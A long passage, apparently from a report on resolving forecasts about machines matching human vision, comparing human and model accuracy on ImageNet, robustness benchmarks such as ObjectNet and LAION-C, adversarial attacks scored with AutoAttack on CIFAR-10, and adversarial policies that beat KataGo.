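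By 2022 machines had caught up with the best labeller as well. Vasudevan and colleagues had five reviewers examine all 676 images that one large model had apparently got wrong. In 298 cases the model was right, the picture was unclear, or the label was faulty. The team then rescored the 1,000 original images that Shankar's labellers had classified. The best model got 98.6% and the best labeller 97.4%, a difference of 12 images. On objects alone the labeller was still ahead, 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of about one image. The review may have helped the models more than the labeller, because the reviewers looked only at images that a model had missed. A person who knew the categories would recognise about 36% of the best model's remaining errors as obvious mistakes.

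According to these studies, machines passed the best trained labeller between 2020 and 2022, rather than in 2015. For inanimate objects, machines had matched but not passed the labeller by 2022.

### Test sets lean towards easy images

An average score can hide a large gap if most of the images are easy. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings et al., 2023) measures an image's difficulty by how long people need to see it to recognize it. The MIT-led team showed people 4,771 images of household objects from ImageNet and from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that people took in their homes. Each image appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing. The viewer then chose the object from a list of 50. Seven people saw each image at each duration, for 200,382 trials in total. An image's minimum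 viewing time is the shortest exposure at which at least half of the viewers recognized it.

Both collections consist mostly of easy pictures, which account for nearly 90% of what a model's score measures. Most models did much worse on the hard pictures, but people tested in a laboratory got almost all of them right when they had 10 seconds.

Suppose that 90% of the images in a test are easy, and that people and a machine both get 99% of those right. On the hard images, people get 95% right and the machine gets 75%. Their overall scores are 98.6% and 96.6%, so a resolver who counts scores within two points of each other as a match would miss the 20-point gap on hard images.

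A picture can be hard to recognize because its content is obscure or because the object is hard to see, and the two are easy to confuse. In MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* (2023), an article about the study, the Anthropic researcher Simon Kornblith says that much of the difficulty in standard benchmarks comes from obscure content, such as dog breeds that the average person can't name. The pictures in this study are hard because of poor lighting, odd angles or objects that block the view. That makes them a better test of vision, and Kornblith thought the best systems of 2023 were only a bit worse than people on them. The researchers cropped each picture around its object, so the study doesn't test whether systems can find objects in clutter.

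### Choosing whom to compare with

The dates below depend heavily on which people are chosen for comparison. The first four rows use ImageNet's five-guess rule. The last two allow one guess and accept any correct label.

| Human standard | Human error | When a machine passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 19% | 2012 (16.4%) |
| Labeller who practised on 100 images | 12.0% | 2013 (11.7%, too close to call), clearly in 2014 (6.7%) |
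| Karpathy, who practised on 500 | 5.1% | February 2015 (4.94%, too close to call), clearly later in 2015 (3.57%) |
| At least one of two labellers is right | 2.4% | 2017 (2.25%, too close to call) |
| Best of five highly trained labellers | 2.6% | 2022 (1.4%) |
| The same labeller, objects only | 1.0% | Not by 2022 (1.2%) |

The median adult is the natural standard for a forecast about "human vision", since ordinary people have it. On ImageNet, though, this standard is too easy for a machine to beat, because ordinary people fail when they don't know what an object is called. A resolver can fix this by keeping only objects that everyone knows, which makes the standard much harder to beat.

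Trained labellers are a suitable comparison when a test uses categories that people have to learn. The resolver should state how much training they had, since the difference between 100 and 500 practice images may account for much of the gap between error rates of 12.0% and 5.1%. With only two labellers, the effect of practice can't be separated from differences in talent.

The best expert is the right comparison for a word like "superhuman", but nobody knows how good the best possible labeller would be. Shankar and colleagues warn that longer training could still raise the labellers' scores. A forecast tied to "the best human" can therefore stay unresolved while more practice might still raise the human score.

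A group's majority answer is usually more accurate than its typical member's. If five people each made independent errors on 5% of images, the majority would be wrong on only about 0.1%. But real errors overlap. Shankar's five labellers all missed the same ten images out of 2,000, nine of them pictures of dogs. Independent errors would almost never produce even one image that all five missed. Voting therefore removes careless slips but still leaves the errors that come from shared ignorance. The 2.4% in the table is more generous than a vote because it counts an image as correct if either labeller got it, which in effect allows ten guesses. It also comes from only 204 images.

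If a forecast says only "match human vision", the most defensible standard is the median score of a reasonably large group of adults, tested on things they know. The resolver should report both the median and how widely the scores vary.

### Time, tools and payment

The same people can also score very differently under different conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 960 questions about pictures from ten benchmarks, each reduced to two possible answers. Participants saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either only after seeing it or both before and after.

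People got 66.9% right after a glimpse with no warning of the question, and 81.0% when they knew the question and had unlimited time. On one benchmark the difference was 24 points. Of 20 AI models that took the same test, 13 beat people in the first condition, but only six beat people in the second. For the other seven of those 13, whether they were "better than humans" depended only on the viewing conditions. Many of the 20 models were small or old, so these counts are weak evidence about the best current systems.

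Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and letting them look at the picture for as long as they want, because models usually get both together. That is a sensible default for a forecast that doesn't mention time. Time limits can also favour people. Shankar's labellers sometimes spent up to 40 minutes on one image, but the extra time went on the images they found hardest. On the original images that typically took them a minute or less, about three quarters of the total, all five labellers beat the best model.

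Tools can matter even more. V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, has a published human score of 98.95%. In the HumanVQA study, people scored only 60.6% on a sample of V\* questions, where guessing would give 50%. They saw each picture at a fixed size and could not zoom in, so some details were probably too small to make out. A machine that beats people under those conditions probably owes some of its lead to the limits of their display. Reference material also helps, as the guide and example pictures did for Shankar's labellers.

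A forecast made today should also say whether the people being compared with machines may use AI. Volkov and colleagues found that trained annotators working with a model label images better than either does alone. If people may use the best available model, "machines beat humans" means that the model alone beats the same model working with a person. That could stay false long after machines outperform unaided people.

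There is less evidence on payment. Mayo and colleagues paid online workers over $10 an hour and laboratory participants $20 for just under an hour. With 10 seconds to look, the laboratory group was nearly 100% accurate, about 10 percentage points better than the online group. But an experimenter in the room also made sure the laboratory group stayed attentive, so pay may have had little to do with the difference. Whatever the cause, a cheap online baseline can understate what attentive people can do by more than the margins that often decide these forecasts.

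Published benchmarks rarely include enough detail for a resolver to check any of this. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports on benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists details that would be equally useful for vision benchmarks: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. If a benchmark's report omits these details, a resolver can ask its creators for them or pay for a small new test. Mayo and colleagues estimate that measuring a dataset's difficulty with their method costs a few hundred dollars.

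## Checking performance on unfamiliar kinds of images

A human baseline applies only to the kind of images people were tested on. To look for a robustness gap, researchers test systems on a second set of images that differs from the standard set and measure how far their scores drop. The drop means little without human scores on the same images, because people may find them harder too.

The best-known tests date from 2018 to 2021. Newer systems have surpassed the ones tested then, so the published scores are out of date, but a resolver can still use the test designs.

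### New photographs gathered by the old recipe

The mildest test uses new images of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt ImageNet's test set from scratch in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took photographs with similar upload dates from Flickr, the image-hosting site that ImageNet's creators had used. Paid online workers then followed the original instructions to pick out the ones that showed each category. Every model scored lower on the new 10,000-image set, ImageNetV2, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 83% to 72% with one guess per image and from 96% to 90% with five. The five-guess drop equals about five years of progress.

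The ranking of the models hardly changed between the old test images and the new ones, and each extra point on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. If researchers had tuned their models to the old images, gains on those images should have carried over less and less to the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were slightly harder for the models.

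Small differences in how the researchers selected images greatly changed the models' scores. The researchers recorded what share of workers had picked each image as an example of its category. When they matched this share to that of the original images as closely as they could, models lost 11.8 points on average. When they used only the images that workers picked most often, models gained 2.1 points. Both sets came from the same pool of photographs, and the researchers had removed wrong labels from both. People have little or none of this weakness. They score about the same on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, according to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020).

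### Odd angles, noise and drawings

ImageNet's photographs mostly show objects in their usual places and positions. In 2019, *ObjectNet*, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, removed these cues by having workers photograph objects at home with the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint chosen at random. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On the shared categories, models scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet, even though most objects were centered and in full view. A later critic found faults in some of ObjectNet's labels, but Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop remained after allowing for them. Since people recognize nearly all such pictures when they have time to look, most of the drop was a real robustness gap.

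Researchers can also test performance by distorting existing pictures. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) applied twelve distortions, including noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. People and three well-known networks then sorted the pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog and chair, so people didn't need to know dog breeds. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds because these networks process an image in a single pass. Across 82,880 trials, the networks did about as well as people when only the colors changed. People did better on every other distortion, by a wide margin for noise, blur and rotation.

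The team then trained new networks on distorted pictures. Each one beat people on the distortion it was trained on, but the skill hardly transferred to other distortions. A network trained on "salt-and-pepper" noise, which turns random pixels black or white, had close to chance accuracy on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to a person. Networks trained on all the distortions except one of these two kinds of noise got only 11% to 14% right on the missing kind, compared with 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise. A high score on a distortion is therefore weak evidence of general robustness if the system was trained on that distortion.

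Three years later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. Models beat people on 12 of the sets, but people still led on five: sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures that gave one object's shape another object's texture. The biggest improvement came from training on more data, between 14 million and 940 million images compared with ImageNet's 1.2 million. The 200-millisecond limit still applied, so people might have led on more of the sets if they had been given more time.

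### Effective robustness

A model can do better on unfamiliar images just because it is better at recognizing images in general. Effective robustness separates this from a specific ability to cope with change. Taori and colleagues define it as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted images. The function β gives the acc₂ expected of an ordinary model with the same acc₁.

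Recht and colleagues found that ordinary models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 falls close to the line 1.11 × (standard ImageNet accuracy) − 20.2. Suppose model A scores 76% on ImageNet and 68% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 64.2% on ImageNetV2, so A's effective robustness is 3.8 points. Model B scores 82% and 71%. The line predicts 70.8%, so B's effective robustness is only 0.2 points, even though B gets more of the new images right.

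Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no effective robustness on natural photographs. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception. Even then, some of the best gains on new photographs were only one or two points, and one model trained on 300 million images gained nothing. How well a model handled artificial distortions was at most a weak sign of how well it would handle new photographs, so a resolver needs evidence on both.

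For a forecast about matching people, the plain difference between machine and human scores on the shifted images matters more than effective robustness (ρ), because a model with no effective robustness could still match people if its general accuracy were high enough. Effective robustness suits forecasts about robustness itself, such as a prediction that a new training method will make classifiers less brittle.

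### LAION-C and models trained on the web

Older distortion tests were based on the assumption that a model had never seen noisy or blurred images in training. This was reasonable for models trained only on ImageNet, but many newer models are trained on hundreds of millions of web images. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found images like those in ImageNet-C, the standard test of noise, blur, bad weather and compression. A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it trained on similar images.

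The replacement test uses six distortions too artificial to be common online, each at five strengths, from nearly harmless to so severe that either people or a standard model could only guess. It has 131,040 images in 16 everyday categories.

Nineteen students took part in the human experiment. Each saw 600 images, 300 with each of two distortions. Each image stayed on screen for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to choose a category. Students earned a bonus for high scores. They practised beforehand on distortions that were not in the test. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths.

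| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar color | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | Shifts parts sideways and separates the color channels | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as short, bent line segments | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with circles, squares and stars | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
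| Stickers | Covers it with small patches of other photographs | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |

The best models match or beat the best people, which Li and colleagues call a "paradigm shift", but people still lead on mosaics by 4.4 points and on glitched pictures by half a point. They also beat every model on vertical lines at the greatest strength. These results don't establish a secure human advantage. With 300 images per person, the standard error on the mosaic score is about 2.9 points, and the best person's score is the highest of only about six people who saw that distortion, so it may reflect luck or ability.

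One model, EVA-02, beat the average person on all six kinds of images, which matters for forecasts that require a single system to do so. General-purpose models were less consistent. GPT-4o averaged 54.1%, against 47.0% for the average person, but did worse than the average person on mosaics and glitched pictures.

The largest machine leads may not reflect better object recognition. The shapes and stickers hid between 62% and 93% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models relied on the background that remained. A model that answers "boat" because some water is visible is right, but it may not have recognized the boat. Training on the test's own distortions can also inflate scores. It raised one model's average accuracy from 57% to 88%, which shows that the images contain enough information for much higher scores. A resolver should check that a system was not trained on the same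 distortions.

LAION-C has no drawings or deliberately odd viewpoints, so it can't show whether people have kept their 2021 lead on sketches and silhouettes. The newest general-purpose models it tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also old. *AdaLoop* (2026) has more recent scores, on 24 kinds of visual puzzle such as jigsaws and paper folding. Accuracy was lower on a set designed to differ from the standard puzzles, falling from 92.6% to 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra, from 87.6% to 73.0% for Gemini 4 Argon and from 71.3% to 48.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Unfamiliar material can evidently still lower the newest models' accuracy. But these puzzles test reasoning more than recognition, and people might also find the second set harder, so the drops are not evidence of a gap between models and people.

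### Whether equal accuracy is enough

Two viewers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different images. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, regard agreement on individual images as a much stricter test than equal accuracy. The usual measure is error consistency, which is the agreement between two viewers on which images they get right and wrong, corrected for chance:

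κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

The observed agreement, p_obs, is the share of images that both viewers get right or both get wrong. The agreement expected by chance, p_exp, is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the two viewers' accuracies. A κ of 1 means that they miss exactly the same images, and 0 means that they agree no more than expected by chance.

The correction for chance matters because accurate viewers agree on most images even when their errors are unrelated. Suppose a person and a machine each get 950 of 1,000 images right. If they never miss the same image, they still agree on 900, or 90%. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so κ is slightly negative, about −0.05. If they share 25 of their 50 errors, they agree on 95% of the images and κ is 0.47.

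By this measure, models have become much less humanlike than their accuracy suggests. Geirhos and colleagues found that on the 12 sets where models beat people in 2021, the more robust models did not make more humanlike errors, though on the other five, errors became more humanlike as accuracy improved. On LAION-C, κ between models and people reached only about 0.45. But each image there had just one human response, so we can't tell from the data how well people would have agreed with one another.

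Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, using images and human answers from the 2021 study. They first put the distortions on a common scale of difficulty for people. They convert each accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the differences near 100%. A distortion's score is the average of these values on the distorted images minus their average on clear ones, divided by their standard deviation on clear ones. People got roughly 90% of the clear images right, and a distortion that cut this to 75% would score about −3.7.

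The scores fell into four groups: almost undistorted, moderately hard, very hard, and so hard that people were guessing. The researchers left the last group out of their comparison of models because people can't agree on what a picture shows if none of them can see it. In the two middle groups, none of the 31 models came close overall to the level of agreement among people. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, were the most consistently humanlike. Vision transformers were often more accurate on clear images than convolutional networks, an older design, but their errors on moderately hard images were less like people's.

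The models in this study are too old to show how the leading systems of late 2026 fail. Using error consistency as a standard for forecasts also penalizes systems for being more accurate than people. If people get 90% right and a machine gets 99%, κ can't exceed 0.17, even when people also miss every image that the machine misses. A resolver who required high error consistency could therefore mark a forecast as failed because the machine made fewer mistakes than people.

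Equal accuracy is therefore enough for a forecast that machines will recognize objects as reliably as people do, provided it holds on each kind of image and not just on average. Error consistency should count only if the forecast says that machines will see the way people do, or if the intended use depends on whether people can anticipate the machine's mistakes. Neither measure covers everything that "vision" might mean. The task in these tests is to identify an object's everyday category, often after a brief look, but Wichmann and Geirhos point out that people can also pick out their own cat among a dozen others. The tests also don't cover deliberate attacks, counting or tracing lines.

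### When to read the evidence

Someone resolving the everyday-objects reading in 2019 would have had to answer no, based on the ObjectNet results alone. A resolver could now answer yes based on LAION-C, if they use distorted photographs as the test of robustness and the average person as the standard. The forecast therefore needs a date on which the resolver will assess the evidence.

This date is separate from the deadline for the technology, because a test may appear long after the system it measures. EVA, a model published in 2023, averages 67.5% on LAION-C, about 20 points above the average person, but LAION-C did not appear until 2025. If a forecast's deadline was the end of 2023, a resolver working in early 2024 would have relied on older tests, while one working today could use this result, so they might reach opposite verdicts about the same systems.

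If a forecast gives only a deadline, the fairest default is to count only systems that existed by then but accept later tests of them. A cut-off for new evidence, perhaps a year after the deadline, keeps the question from staying open forever.

The resolver also has to limit which images count. Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2018 that the number of possible distortions is unlimited. A critic who keeps inventing new ones will therefore probably find one that a given system fails on. A famous old test, on the other hand, can make a system look more robust than it is, because the test's images may have been in the training data. It is better to commission a few new kinds of images, chosen by someone who hasn't seen how the systems perform on them, and to test people on the same images.

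## Deciding whether adversarial failures count

An attacker studies one system and searches for images on which it fails, whereas an ordinary tester picks new images without knowing how systems do on them. The system's score on the attacker's images shows how badly it can do when someone is trying to fool it, not how often it fails in ordinary use. Before counting such failures against a forecast, a resolver needs to know what the attacker was allowed to change and how well people do on the same images.

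### What the attacker may change

A classifier's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets further from the correct one. To make an adversarial example from an image x, the attacker looks for the change δ that does the most damage within a size limit ε:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label, L is the loss, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value in the image.

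Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 10,000 small test photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The usual limit on attacks for this benchmark is 8/255, which means the attacker may change all 3,072 values in a photograph, each by up to 8, or about 3% of the full range. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

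The standard way to find a damaging change is projected gradient descent, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes it step by step. The attack starts from a small random change. For every value in the image, it calculates whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss, then moves the value slightly in that direction. It pulls back any value that has moved past the limit, and the process repeats. The attacker needs the network's internal weights for this calculation, and nobody has the equivalent for a human brain.

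### Measuring robustness with AutoAttack

A system's adversarial robustness is the accuracy it keeps when an attacker may make any change within a set limit. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images the system still gets right. This score can be too high but not too low, because a better attack might succeed where the first ones failed.

AutoAttack, the usual test, combines four attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists them as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, and they differ in their loss functions. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. Square tries random square patches and keeps those that help, without access to the network's weights. An image counts as correct only if the classifier classifies it correctly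 under all four attacks.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinary classifier that labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but 0.0% of attacked ones. The main defense is adversarial training, in which researchers also attack the training images so the network learns to label them correctly. An early version from 2018 scored 44.04% under attack, while the current leader, from Bartoldson and colleagues, scores 73.71%.

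A resolver should check which column of the RobustBench leaderboard a forecast refers to. MeanSparse, a modified version of the leading model, has a higher AutoAttack score than that model, at 75.28%, but a stronger attack designed for it cut its accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still calls it the most robust model. Another defense fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers tried attacks that had succeeded against a related model. Small changes in the test procedure also affect scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out FAB and tested only a quarter of the images, which made its scores about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

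Making models robust also reduces their accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with undefended ones and found that the defended models were nearly always less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended model gets 99.5% right, about six points more than the most robust ones. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models average 77.9%, compared with 91.0% for the best undefended model. These large gaps matter if a forecast requires a single system to do everything, because one model may match people on ordinary images and another may resist attacks fairly well, without any model doing both.

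### A forecast made about this gap

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the prediction platform Hypermind, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. The table shows how their first-year forecasts turned out.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
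|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (specialist multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only one of the four benchmarks on which progress fell short of the forecast. The result was still within the range the forecasters had thought possible, while the results for MATH and MMLU were outside their 90% intervals. But RobustBench dates its 66.58% model to March 2021, before the contest opened, so there was no gain in a year when the forecasters had expected almost four points.

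Steinhardt's grading the following year covered MATH and MMLU but not CIFAR-10, so the later answers have to come from the leaderboard. They were probably about 70.7% for June 2023 and 73.7% for June 2024. Both answers depend on counting preprints, since the papers behind them appeared at conferences in July, a few weeks after the deadlines. Counting preprints seems fair, because the 2022 answer matches one too. For June 2025, the answer is 73.7% if the question means accuracy under the strongest known attack and 75.3% if it means the AutoAttack score alone.

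The 70.4% forecast for mid-2022 therefore came true about a year late. On MATH, the same forecasters had predicted 52% for 2025, and the best system came within two points of that three years early, on the day the 2022 questions resolved. If the result had come a day later, the record at resolution would have been near 7%, below the 2022 forecast instead of far above it.

Rapid progress elsewhere in AI is therefore a poor guide to progress on robustness. The CIFAR-10 record has hardly changed since 2024. The leader was the same in an April 2026 copy of RobustBench, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked it first that June. This may be partly because researchers have lost interest in an old benchmark with tiny pictures. The leaderboard also consists of specialized classifiers, so it doesn't show how well the leading general-purpose models of late 2026 would resist the same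 attacks.

### People misread attacked images too

Machines are closer to human performance than their distance from 100% suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues first asked whether more computing power would close the gap. They trained classifiers of many sizes on artificial CIFAR-10 images of varying number and quality, then fitted curves to predict how larger ones would do. The curves rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimated at 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of the time. This estimate assumes 2024 methods, so a better training method could make it obsolete.

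To find out why the curves level off below 100%, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had got wrong, and on average they classified about 64% correctly. Assuming they would have got the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, so the human level on this test is below 100%.

The team judged 727 of the 2,629 altered pictures invalid, either because no object was clear or because the picture seemed to show something other than what its official label named. One attack, for example, had changed a picture of a horse enough that people no longer saw a horse. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the human viewers made the same wrong choice as the model, so scoring against the official label penalizes the model for agreeing with people.

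Removing the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The gap hardly changes, from 16.8 points to 17.0, so bad labels don't explain why people are ahead, although they are a reason not to expect a score of 100%.

The human figure is also uncertain, even though it is given to two decimal places. The three viewers never saw the 7,371 images that the model got right. If they had got 2% of those wrong, their overall accuracy would have been about 89.0%. They were also researchers on the project, and three people are too few to represent adults in general.

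The 90% human score applies only to the set of images used to measure it. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research which found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. As models improve, the attacks that still fool them may produce more images that people can't recognize either. A forecast of "human-level robustness" on CIFAR-10 therefore needs a new human score for each model tested, measured on the images made to attack that model, rather than a fixed threshold of 90%.

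### The case against counting them

Even with good labels, the comparison favors people, because the attacker tailors each image to the weaknesses of one network and then shows people the same image. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their human results don't represent how people would do against images tailored to human weaknesses.

Their test of GPT-4 shows that a system can look robust merely because nobody attacked it. Without any special defense, GPT-4 would have scored 85.31% by the same calculation as the human figure, well above the 73.71% of the most robust classifier. But the attacker had aimed the images at the classifier. GPT-4 got only 44.12% of the 2,629 difficult images right, and its overall score is based on the assumption that it would get all the others right. People may also look robust merely because nobody attacked them.

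Nobody can run the equivalent search on a person, because it would require either a working model of that person's visual system or an enormous number of trials. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) mentions neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that biological vision may also have adversarial weaknesses, which stay hidden because individuals are hard to target.

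There is some evidence for this. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Elsayed and others in which images made to fool ordinary networks also fooled people, but only when they had limited time to look. People may fail to correctly categorize images made to fool robust networks even with extra time. On this view, the main difference between people and a machine that fails under attack may be that the machine is easier to experiment on. Requiring that the machine never be fooled would hold it to a higher standard than anyone applies to people.

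The argument is strongest against forecasts about how well a machine sees, and much weaker against forecasts about what it can be trusted to do. If a stranger can slightly alter a banned picture and get it past an automated filter, the filter's owner has a problem, whether or not a similar trick might in theory work on a human moderator.

### The case for counting them

Reznik and colleagues offer a way to compare a person with the system under test using images that target neither. They began with four classifiers adversarially trained on ImageNet. For each pair, they searched for images that the two classifiers labeled differently with high confidence. For example, one might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. They ran the search through an image generator, which kept the results from becoming meaningless noise.

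This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people then judged them, ten to an image, by choosing between the two labels with no time limit. People agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time. Random guessing would agree with people 50% of the time, so the classifiers got a little over halfway from chance to the level of agreement among people.

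The four original classifiers did no better than chance, agreeing with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers in each pair always disagreed, so a person who sided with one sided against the other. One classifier could still have matched people well at the others' expense, but none did. People's answers were consistent enough to make that possible, since the majority choice of the other nine viewers predicted an individual's answer at least 85% of the time.

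The 67.3% is harder to dismiss as the result of an unfair attack, because nobody had tuned the images against those 17 classifiers. Still, Reznik and colleagues chose images on which robust classifiers disagreed, and did not look for ones on which people disagreed. Other classifiers trained in similar ways probably share some of their quirks, which would lower their agreement with people. The 14-point difference is therefore good evidence that these systems draw category boundaries differently from people, but it may overstate how often this would matter with ordinary pictures.

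The study also found no sign that classifiers with higher robustness scores agreed more with people. The 8/255 test, or the 4/255 version used on ImageNet, covers only images very close to each original photograph, and the study's images were well outside that range. A resolver shouldn't treat a high RobustBench score as proof that a system sees as people do.

Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by changing an image heavily while keeping the classifier's answer correct. The altered images looked like colored noise, but the classifier still gave the right label with almost full confidence. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy stayed at 100%, while the accuracy of a second network, used as a proxy for a human viewer, fell to 48.5%. A pilot with five people also found a gap. The classifier would look superhuman on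 these images by accuracy alone, but it was probably responding to a pattern made for it rather than detecting an object that people had missed, because in a version of the test with ImageNet pictures, a different network kept the right label on only about 10% of them. Adversarial training did not protect against this attack.

### Go programs that lose to weaker opponents

The same question arises in Go, where machines are clearly ahead of humans on average. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers trained solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The attackers are not better than KataGo at Go in general. The most successful one steers the game toward positions that KataGo misjudges, in which stones form a closed loop.

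KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, adding such positions to the program's practice. This gradually made KataGo immune to the original attacker. The researchers then trained the attacker further, using the equivalent of about 1,155 days on a single graphics chip, and it began to win again. It won 47% of 400 games against a defended version that examined 4,096 positions before each move, and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo examined 100,000.

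A follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), found similar results after more rounds of defense. A new attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which again examined 4,096 positions a move. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the latest attackers to the training data. Another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move.

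Adversarial training did make attacks require more resources and succeed less often than against undefended versions. The 2022 paper called it plausible that much more adversarial training could put attacks out of practical reach. But each defense worked mainly against attackers that already existed. Likewise, a vision system that withstands today's AutoAttack has withstood four known attacks, so a forecast that requires robustness needs to allow for new ones.

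The Go results are consistent with machines playing better than people. The losses change the answer to a forecast that no amateur could beat the program, because that forecast is about its worst games, but not to a forecast that it would beat the world's best players in a match, which is about typical strength. In one respect the Go losses are harder to discount than failures on altered photographs, because the attackers make only legal moves and responding to whatever the opponent plays is part of the game. An altered photograph is outside the task unless the forecast includes people who tamper with images.

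A strong human player who lost twice to the same trick would start looking for it, but a program with fixed weights will keep losing to it until someone retrains it. The risk of relying on such a system therefore depends on how fast its developers can respond, as well as how often it fails.

### Which forecasts these failures can defeat

The wording of a forecast usually determines whether adversarial failures count. If "match human vision" meant beating the human error rate on ImageNet, they don't count, because that test contains no attacks. If it meant that machines could replace human sight in any job, they clearly count, because guards, customs officers and content moderators all deal with people who want to deceive them. A machine that fails when someone alters an image can't do those jobs unaided, even if the attacker has an advantage that nobody could have over a person.

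The everyday-objects reading is the difficult one because it leaves open whether the machine faces an opponent. The best default is to leave attacks out of the verdict and report them next to it. A critic who adds attacks afterwards changes the conditions, and the forecaster can reasonably complain that the comparison is lopsided. The default is to count attacks if the forecaster called the machine "as hard to fool as a person" or offered security as a reason to use it.

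If attacks count, the result can depend on how much access the attacker has to the system. An attacker who has the network's weights can do more than one who can only submit pictures, but hiding the weights doesn't fully protect the system. The search that Reznik and colleagues used needs only the probabilities a classifier reports for each label, which some commercial systems give to any customer. If the forecast is about jobs, the resolver should assume whatever access a real attacker would have, while full access gives the most demanding test of a forecast about vision in general.

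A usable condition might require a system to do at least as well as the median of 20 adults on the same attacked photographs. The adults would have no time limit, and the attack would be the strongest published by the resolution date, with no pixel changed by more than 8/255. Viewers who had not seen the original labels would first remove any picture that no longer showed its object. On the evidence to mid-2026, the classifiers on RobustBench would probably fail, since the best of them scores about 17 points below the three human viewers with or without the invalid pictures. The leading general-purpose systems have no comparable score, so a resolver would have to commission the test.

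## Weighing failures on visual tasks that people find easy

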